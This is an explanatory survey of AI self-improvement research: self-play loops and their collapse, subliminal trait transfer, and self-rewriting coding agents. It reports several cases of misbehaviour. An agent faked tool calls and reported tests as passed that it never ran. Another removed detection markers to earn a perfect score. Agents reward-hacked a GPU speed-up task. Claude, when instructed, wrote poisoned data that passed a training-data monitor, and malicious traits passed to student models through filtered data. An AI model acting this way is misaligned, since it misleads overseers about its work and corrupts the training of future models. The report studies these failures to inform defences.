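Greenblatt also estimates that a company with a budget of $1 billion could afford a million environments at $1,000 each. He thinks it is reasonable to spend about as much on making an environment as on the computing needed to train in it. For a hard programming task, he puts that computing at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts. A reader of the Redwood Research post objected that 10,000 attempts would be more realistic. SPADE is near the low end of Greenblatt's range, with 80 attempts at each game and 144 at each tool-use environment. If the reader is right about large companies, it would be reasonable under Greenblatt's rule to spend even more on each environment.

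AI could write the environments and start a feedback loop in which better agents make better environments, which train still better agents. Greenblatt accepts that this could accelerate progress but expects the effect to build gradually, because AI will help people make mediocre environments long before it can make excellent ones alone. In September 2025 he guessed that an agent would need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to do this work mostly on its own, and that this was perhaps three years away. Another reader thought he gave too little weight to this route to recursive self-improvement.

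The evidence since then is mixed. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic counts against Greenblatt's expectation of a steady trend, but it doesn't isolate the effect of environments. SPADE supports the feedback loop somewhat, since its advantage over the human-engineered set was much larger for the 30-billion-weight model than for the two smaller ones. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer can't write environments more complex than its base model can express. SPADE's training method is also fixed, so the loop improves the environments but not the way the model learns from them.

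### Passing on traits that nobody chose

A model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's preferences even when the data never mentions them. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers, then trained a student model to imitate the lists. The student, a small version of GPT-4.1, named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards.

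Cloud and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with a teacher that gave malicious advice, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave malicious answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the two models having started from the same weights. In a simplified version, the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how a small change in weights alters a model's output on the number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, and one training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between that step and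 the teacher's change is

$$\delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step can't move the student away from the change that gave the teacher its preference for owls, and usually moves it closer. The calculation doesn't require the data to mention owls, so filtering by content doesn't work.

It would be easy to avoid the problem if the effect stopped when teacher and student came from different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it becomes much weaker but doesn't disappear. They trained many small students and counted how often one favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did:

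| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small model while training all the weights. They found it in on-policy distillation too, an increasingly common training method in which the student model writes the text and the teacher model supplies probabilities for each next word.

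Scrambling the data can't guarantee that a student won't pick up its teacher's traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

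Testing the student for the teacher's trait isn't enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. A trait can also persist through a chain of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the teacher's number lists. They trained each later copy on lists from the one before it, for ten generations of students. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. After the large initial drop, the rate fell by about a tenth of its previous value per generation.

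When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions before each conversation, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait. A behavioral test run without those instructions would therefore have missed it. The figures may overstate how well traits usually persist, because the researchers chose two of their three teachers partly for producing many usable lists.

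These experiments apply most directly to teachers that write examples for a student to imitate. SPADE's agent learns from rewards for its own actions, so a hidden pattern in the designer's code would affect its weights less directly. But the designer still decides which actions earn a reward, so a biased verifier could make the agent biased without any hidden pattern.

### Can screening catch harmful training data?

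An agent that can train other agents could also write harmful training data on purpose. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated monitor, similar to the ones Anthropic uses on its real training data, would stop this. They instructed Claude to write data that would pass the monitor and make a small research model broadly misaligned, meaning that the model would behave badly well beyond the subject of the data. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

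The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. Claude could practice against the monitor, which was the only defense, whereas Anthropic uses several. Claude was also following instructions, so the result doesn't suggest that it would sabotage a student unasked. But it shows that data can pass a realistic screen and still do harm, which matters for any loop where the screen replaces human review. Balcells Obeso and colleagues propose using the examples they found to test and improve future monitors.

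Other defenses change how the student is trained instead of screening the data. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, covers tests of three: mixing in ordinary data, further training on helpful and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, which presents the bad behavior during training as something the user asked for. All three suppressed this kind of broad misalignment on the standard test, but it reappeared in some other contexts.

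In its October 2026 filing for a share sale, Anthropic warned investors that misaligned models used inside the company could introduce flaws into the training of future models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The company also acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal use of its models and may miss subtle cases.

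## Why do closed loops stall or collapse?

Self-generated training data can damage a model even without an adversary. R-Zero, a self-play method that treats a solver's most common answer as correct, improved a 4-billion-parameter model at mathematics for three rounds. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) extended the training to ten rounds, and the model ended 11.57 points below its starting score.

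A lasting loss of real ability like this is called collapse. The reward often stays high while it happens, so the loop's own measurements may not reveal it. A loop can also stall, which means it stops improving but doesn't get worse. Four problems explain most known cases: errors in the training data produce more errors, the model earns rewards for agreeing with itself instead of being right, the tasks lose variety, and the proposer runs out of tasks that the solver can learn from.

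### Agreement mistaken for truth

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) investigates what causes collapse by separately varying two parts of a self-play loop. These are the data gate, which controls which self-made tasks may enter training, and the reward, which determines what the model learns from them.

The loop follows the design of Absolute Zero, but the solver only has to predict what each Python program will print. The gate runs each program twice and admits it to training only if it works and prints the same thing both times. With the gate off, any response in the right format enters training.

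The solver attempts each task 16 times. Under a grounded reward, an attempt earns 1 if it matches what Python printed and 0 otherwise. Under a self-consistency reward, attempt $i$ earns the share of all attempts that gave the same answer:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a_i]$$

If twelve attempts answer 7 and four answer 9, each 7 earns 0.75 and each 9 earns 0.25, the share of attempts that gave that answer, regardless of what the program prints. The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. For a grounded proposer, a failure is an answer that differs from Python's output, while for an ungrounded proposer it is an answer that differs from the one the proposer gave when it wrote the task.

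Pu and colleagues trained seven combinations on Python. They repeated them in a miniature language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where every valid program has exactly one possible output. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the miniature language. These are the scores afterwards:

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Miniature language |
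|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one graded on the true output, as long as the gate was in place. In every run without the gate, the solver lost nearly all its ability.

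The ungated runs failed because a solver with a self-consistency reward can raise its score by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Once all 16 attempts agree, each earns a reward of 1. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, so a wrong answer becomes permanent. Within about 200 steps, the solver's average reward exceeded its true accuracy by almost 1, the largest possible gap.

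Solvers with a grounded reward failed because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output can change from run to run, such as those that print a set in no fixed order. The recorded answer to such a program is partly random, so solvers learn little from it even with a grounded reward. The miniature language can't produce such programs, and grounded solvers there stayed close to their starting level without a gate.

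Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters training matters more than how the reward scores it. Their Python results support this, but their results in the miniature language show that a grounded reward can prevent collapse when every task has a clear answer. The gate is also an outside check, because it depends on Python to run the programs. The stable self-consistency runs therefore relied on outside feedback, even though their reward did not. R-Zero has no equivalent way to test whether a mathematics question makes sense.

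All the runs used one model with 4 billion parameters and very narrow tasks, so the results may not carry over to large models or to agents that work for hours. The gains on the miniature language were also small. The best ungated run scored only two points below the worst gated one, and chance could easily move a score by four points because the test had 150 problems.

### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

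When the gate was off and the solver had a self-consistency reward, the solver collapsed in fewer steps with a grounded proposer, one rewarded on true answers, than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues think this happened because the grounded proposer wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to agree on an answer. The solver's reward never compared that answer with Python's output, so clearer tasks only helped the solver become consistent sooner. With the gate on, training with the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

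The evidence for this explanation is thin. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. On the miniature language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18. Pu and colleagues also argue elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean tasks speed up agreement.

### Errors that feed on themselves

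Pu and colleagues then had the gate admit a fixed share of the programs that failed its test. They used the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency reward. Accuracy on Python was 0.674 when the gate admitted none of the failed programs and 0.651 when it admitted 20% of them, but only 0.004 when it admitted 40%.

The drop was so steep because bad tasks affect both roles. They teach the solver to agree on baseless answers, which changes the proposer's rewards and so the tasks it writes next. If more of those are bad, the same leak lets in more of them. A fixed set of tasks has no such feedback. Earlier theory for fixed tasks predicts that learning turns harmful only if a checker accepts bad items more often than good ones, so that

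$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad}) < 0$$

Pu and colleagues' gate accepted every good program and 40% of bad ones, so $J$ was 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. That value should have been safe, but the loop still collapsed.

Warning signs had appeared much earlier. With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed. An average over several kinds of test still looked normal with a 40% leak, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

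The exact thresholds deserve less weight. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. Yet a run with the same leak from the start averaged 0.668 late in training. A late leak seems unlikely to be so much worse than an early one, so the difference may only reflect variation between single runs.

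In R-Zero, the errors enter through the answers. Huang and colleagues used another AI model to check the majority answers that served as labels. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles. The scores below are averages on mathematics tests:

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
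| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

As the questions get harder, the solver's majority answer is wrong more often. Huang and colleagues suspect that a single model does worse because it is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. The size of the decline depends on who checks the labels. In a separate check with a different AI model, 63% of the third round's labels were correct. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports the same trend with human-verified answers, with label accuracy in a similar loop falling from 83% to 65% over five rounds.

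Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The two-model version was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were right, whereas a much smaller model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right.

Li and colleagues found that the questions themselves were another source of error. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to check samples for missing conditions, contradictions and similar faults. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in R-Zero's first round to 39.5% in its fifth. Huang and colleagues had hoped to remove senseless questions by keeping only those on which the solver's answers moderately agreed. But only 27.6% of the questions that passed this filter were valid, probably because faulty questions often split the solver's answers and the filter selects for such splits.

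To measure how much invalid questions hurt training, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions, while the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model scored 46.2 before training, 49.9 after training on the repaired set, and 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions, so the invalid questions cancelled nearly all the benefit of the valid ones.

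### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues suggest that R-Zero may also suffer from model collapse, a more general problem. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output. Rare material disappears first, and later models' output becomes less and less varied.

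Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a rare kind of sentence makes up one in every 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by its predecessor. The chance that none of them is of the rare kind is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from and may never write such a sentence. Limits on what a model can represent and flaws in its training add more errors.

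Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues' experiment only partly represents self-play, because their models imitated whatever their predecessors wrote, while a verifier in a self-play loop can reject bad answers. R-Zero is closer to the experiment than Absolute Zero is, because R-Zero's labels also come from the model.

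### How far can a model's own judgment take it?

A model can sometimes recognize a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{checked}}) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of all the model's answers, and $J(f_{\text{checked}})$ is the average after the model discards the ones it considers wrong. If 60% of all its answers are right and 70% of the ones it keeps are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Training on the kept answers can raise the model's accuracy to about 70%, but to improve further it has to find mistakes among its improved answers too.

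On school-level mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for a 72-billion-weight model as for a 7-billion-weight one. The smaller model's answers also became less varied. It succeeded more often with a few attempts at a problem but less often with many, perhaps because it had rejected correct answers it rarely gave. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found after ordinary reinforcement learning.

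The size of the gap depends on the task. For trivia questions it was below one point, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion weights gained 17 points by checking its own answers, while smaller models from the same family gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may be better at checking their own work. Better checking would only raise the limit on how far a model can improve, because the model still gets no new information from outside.

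### Tasks that lose variety

A solver learns little from repeating the same solution, even when its answers are correct. Li and colleagues sorted 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round by mathematical task, and three types made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it compares questions by the words they share. This split the most common type into 22 groups, so the proposer could keep generating the same kind of problem in different words.

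The proposer's questions can lose variety very early. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), nearly all the loss came between the first and second rounds, while measures of variety based on wording stayed flat. Randomly barring the proposer from parts of its vocabulary kept the questions more varied. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, instead rewards the proposer for covering neglected areas of mathematics, and reports gains of nearly four points over R-Zero on each of two tests.

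A proposer can also keep writing new problems that are poor practice for the solver. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean by practicing on related theorems that a proposer wrote. When rewarded only for difficulty, the proposer began to write theorems with long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with under 10% of the original problems. Lean could check every proof, so the solver was learning from correct answers, and it had more solvable problems to practice on. But the extra problems didn't help it prove the theorems the researchers cared about.

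### Running out of useful tasks

Pu and colleagues' strict gate prevented collapse but didn't keep the model improving. When both rewards were grounded, the model learned quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then improved slowly by practicing on stored problems, and stopped improving around step 440. By the late stages of the strict run with the self-consistency reward, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered training.

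So few tasks got through more because few suited the solver's level than because of the gate. Loosening the gate slightly didn't increase the supply of usable tasks. Their share rose only when the gate was so loose that the solver collapsed.

Keeping the proposer fixed doesn't solve this. When Bailey and colleagues did so, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer could write. A proposer that is being trained can also stop improving if the solver becomes too predictable. With one common training method, the solver came to solve each problem either every time or never. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it couldn't learn to write better problems, and self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

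Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, offer a way to notice when a loop is running out. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. If the small model fits perfectly, the increase is

$$C_t = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

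where $p_t$ describes the text of round $t$, KL measures how much it differs from the previous round's, and $H$ measures its variety. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, this quantity reached zero in round three. Accuracy peaked in round four and began its decline in round nine. Four common warning signals, including the variety of wording, showed no clear trend.

Wang and colleagues stop training when the measure stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. This rule could keep a developer from training past the peak, but the measure doesn't test quality, because a round of nonsense would also be hard to predict.

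### Self-guided self-play

Bailey and colleagues' remedy for the convoluted theorems was to add a third role, the guide. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler, related one. The guide, a frozen copy of the starting model, scores how relevant and how clearly stated it is. The proposer's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

where $R_{\text{solve}}$ is the solver's failure rate, set to zero for problems that it never solves or finds easiest. Suppose the solver proves a convoluted theorem in one of eight attempts and the guide gives it 0.2. The reward is 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clean theorem that the solver proves half the time, with a guide score of 0.9, earns 0.45.

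On 3,323 problems, the researchers estimated that this method would eventually solve 7% more than their best version of ordinary reinforcement learning. It also made progress on problems that ordinary training never solved. After 200 rounds and about 1,600 attempts at each problem, their 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the set than a related 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had also trained on these problems.

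The guide contributed less than the headline result suggests. The projected share of problems solved was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the estimates varied by about 1.1 points depending on which data the researchers used. Basing new problems on unsolved ones seems to have mattered more, because a proposer that neither did this nor used the guide was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The guide also relied on human judgment, since the researchers had read generated problems and revised its instructions whenever they found a flaw.

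### What keeps a loop running

Loops last longer when something other than the model can reject its mistakes. Ren and colleagues note that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that revised its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules. More recently, researchers have largely given up on having models correct their reasoning unaided, according to Chen and colleagues. Almost every new system they surveyed uses an outside signal, such as the result of running code.

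Fresh material from outside also helps. In SPADE, documents kept the environments varied, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks when a proposer runs out of new ones. For models that imitate generated text, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. How much real data a loop needs is still uncertain, but *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of real data aren't enough and that more is required than earlier work implied.

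Difficulty filters work better when combined with checks on validity and variety. Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labeled by GPT-5.6-Sol. A frozen copy of the starting model then compares each new question with eight others and rejects it if any of them poses the same task. The proposer is rewarded for difficulty only if its question passes both checks. If one type makes up a share $p$ of the questions, a question of that type passes the variety check with a probability of about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 10% and 6% when it is 30%. The proposer therefore quickly stops earning rewards for a common type.

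After ten rounds, R-Quest's model scored 5.75 points above its starting level and 17 points above R-Zero's model. It still learned from majority answers, so better questions were enough to prevent the collapse for at least ten rounds. Its score was highest in the tenth and last round, and nobody has shown where it would level off.

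## Can an agent rewrite its own code and get better at doing so?

Self-play methods such as R-Quest change a model's weights, but people write the training procedure, which stays the same. An agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can rewrite it, including the parts it uses for rewriting. Several systems now do this, and the rewritten agents solve more tasks than the originals. There is much less evidence that they are also better at producing the next rewrite.

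### From proof to testing

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. One part of the machine works on a task while another searches for proofs about the machine itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the code, the environment and a utility $u$, a number that measures how well the machine achieves its goal. The machine makes a change only when it has proved that

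$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep the current code and go on searching}]$$

A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. The comparison includes further searching because a modest change now could rule out a better one later. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. If its axioms are true, every rewrite raises its expected utility.

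Nobody has found a practical way to build a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The tool sounds useful, but it might confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained. No known axioms would let anyone prove how a model with billions of weights will behave. Even with good axioms, the machine would miss some useful changes, because Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof.

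Later systems therefore make a change first and then test it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this line of work from Schmidhuber's proposal to agents that can also edit their own procedure for making edits. Testing is practical, but it doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement, because the rewrite can pass by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

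The Darwin Gödel Machine, which academic researchers built with Sakana AI, starts with a simple coding agent. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files, and its language model never changes. It is the first entry in an archive of agents, which grows as the system repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent:** the system picks an agent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few working descendants, but every agent has some chance.
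2. **Choose a change:** a procedure that people wrote examines the parent's code and its test results, then describes one feature to add.
3. **Edit:** the parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. **Test:** the new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and promising agents attempt more. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports mentioned earlier, the best ones attempt 200.
5. **Return to the archive:** the new agent joins if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

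After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Many of the useful changes were simple. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and another made it attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best result. The best agents matched or beat open-source agents that people had designed, but not the best commercial ones.

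The Polyglot gain was partly luck, because the run scored agents on only 50 tasks and the highest score among many agents tends to overstate that agent's ability. The same agent scored 30.7% on the full set. The 50% on SWE-bench may be inflated for the same reason. But the improvement carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19%.

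Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent made every edit, and scores rose early and then leveled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. It made very little progress because one bad edit made later improvements harder. The full system could recover from bad edits. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent twice included a version that scored lower than its parent. This supports Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone argument, although here the archive served a fixed goal.

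A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees. The improvements it found were mostly ones that a skilled engineer might have suggested.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the agent from faking tool use. In very long conversations, the agent's language model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result instead of using the tool. It once reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

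To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code label every real tool call with special markers. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked a tool call. An agent could earn up to 2 points per task, one for avoiding fake calls and one for then using real tools throughout.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried fixes such as deleting results that no tool had produced. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two edits. It had removed the markers it was told to leave alone, so the check found nothing even though the problem remained.

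The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents. Cheating was more common when the program was visible, but hiding it didn't prevent cheating, because the agents could edit the code that produced the markers. If the researchers had gone by the score alone, they would have chosen the cheating agent over the honest one.

### Letting the agent edit its editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, since rewriting its scaffold is a programming task. The assumption fails for most other work, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code.

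The coding agent that solves the most tasks may not produce the best descendants. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well all its descendants perform. Suppose one agent solves 45% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, while another solves 35% and its descendants average 40%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor the first as a parent if both had the same number of children, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor the second.

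*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption in a different way. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that edits the program. The editing part belongs to the program, so it can rewrite itself. It also chooses what to change, whereas a fixed procedure does this in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main experiments, people still set the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents, and the language model stayed the same.

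After 100 rounds, the agents' median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, though the first agent scored zero only because it didn't answer in the required format. The score for writing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.590 and 0.348, close enough to the agents' final scores that the differences could be due to chance.

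The hyperagents also built tools for improving themselves, such as a record of past scores and a memory of what had gone wrong. In one memory entry, an agent noted that its latest version accepted 94% of papers and had dropped to 52% accuracy. It traced this to an overcorrection and gave the next version stricter grounds for rejection.

To find out whether the editing part had really improved, Zhang and colleagues moved it to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped it from changing any further and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. If $M$ is the editing part, $A$ is the starting agent and $s$ is the score on test problems that the agents never saw, the measure is

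$$\text{imp@50}(M) = s(\text{best agent } M \text{ produces in 50 attempts}) - s(A)$$

They chose the best agent on separate problems, so that a lucky test score couldn't decide the winner. These are the median gains over five runs:

| Editing part | Task-solving part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | From earlier runs | 0.10 |
| From earlier runs | Original | 0.62 |
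| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the editing part, which is good evidence that these agents had become better at improving agents. But the original editor was a very weak comparison. The starting grader scored zero because of its formatting, and the original editor usually failed to fix even that in 50 attempts.

The advantage almost disappeared in longer runs where the editing part could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.64 and those without it 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier experience seems to have given hyperagents a head start rather than a lasting advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

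### A rewritten agent against a human-built one

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The company Weco AI compared a rewritten agent with one that its engineers had developed over two years.

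The research agent sees one set of scores as it works, but the system grades it on data it never sees. The grade is the average score of the solutions the agent chose, one for each task. The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749. The original research agent always tried to improve its best solution and put its entire history into each prompt. The final agent switches between five styles of solution and reads a short summary instead of the full history. This made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter, which allows more attempts on a fixed budget.

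Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on tasks that had played no part in the rewriting:

| Test | Original agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (rating) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning contests (percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine-learning research code (% improvement) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

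The final agent clearly beat the human-built one only in the programming contests, where the human-built agent was no better than the original. The machine-learning results are practically ties. The weather result is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a single task with three runs per agent, and the human-built agent's results varied widely.

The eight days of automated work built on the engineers' two years of work rather than replacing it. The outer agent that wrote all the rewrites was Weco's human-built agent, and it ran on a stronger language model than the agents it was rewriting.

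### Gains that didn't last

Testing on hidden data revealed many false gains. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores, so a system that relied on those scores would have kept those rewrites.

Some of the accepted gains may still be luck. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 in the grade as noise, and the seven accepted rewrites added only about 0.011 each on average. One of the final agent's changes also repaired a scoring program that failed every test case whenever one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it could raise the grade without making the agent better at research, so the separate tests are better evidence of improvement than the grade.

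The researchers also looked for reward hacking on a new kind of task, speeding up small programs for graphics processors. They counted a result as hacking if a program ran faster on its own but lost more than half of that gain, or crashed, when they used it to train a model. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. With only 38 cases, the final agent hacked in about 12 and the human-built agent in about 15, which is a slight difference. The drop from the original agent's roughly 21 cases is more convincing, though the team doesn't know which rewrites caused it.

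### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

An AI system can also help improve itself without editing its scaffold. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to a program that people provide. Automatic tests score each version, and the system builds on the promising ones. Chen and colleagues count it among the systems whose discoveries are used in the infrastructure for developing AI.

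One of those programs carried out a basic calculation used in training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was small because the calculation seems to take up only about a twentieth of the training time.

This is a feedback loop, since Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But each cycle takes months because the benefit arrives only with a new model. Faster training also doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next speed-up unless Google uses the savings to improve it.

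### How recursive are these systems?

*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes five levels of self-improvement. At level 1, people make every change. At level 2, the system suggests changes, but people check and apply them. At level 3, it does all of this itself through an improvement process that it can't alter. A level 4 system can also rewrite that process within a limited field, and a level 5 system can do so across many fields. By these definitions, the systems fit roughly as follows:

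| System | What it can change | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, in Gemini's training | A program that engineers then choose whether to use | 2 |
| AIDE² | The research agent, but not the agent that rewrites it | 3 |
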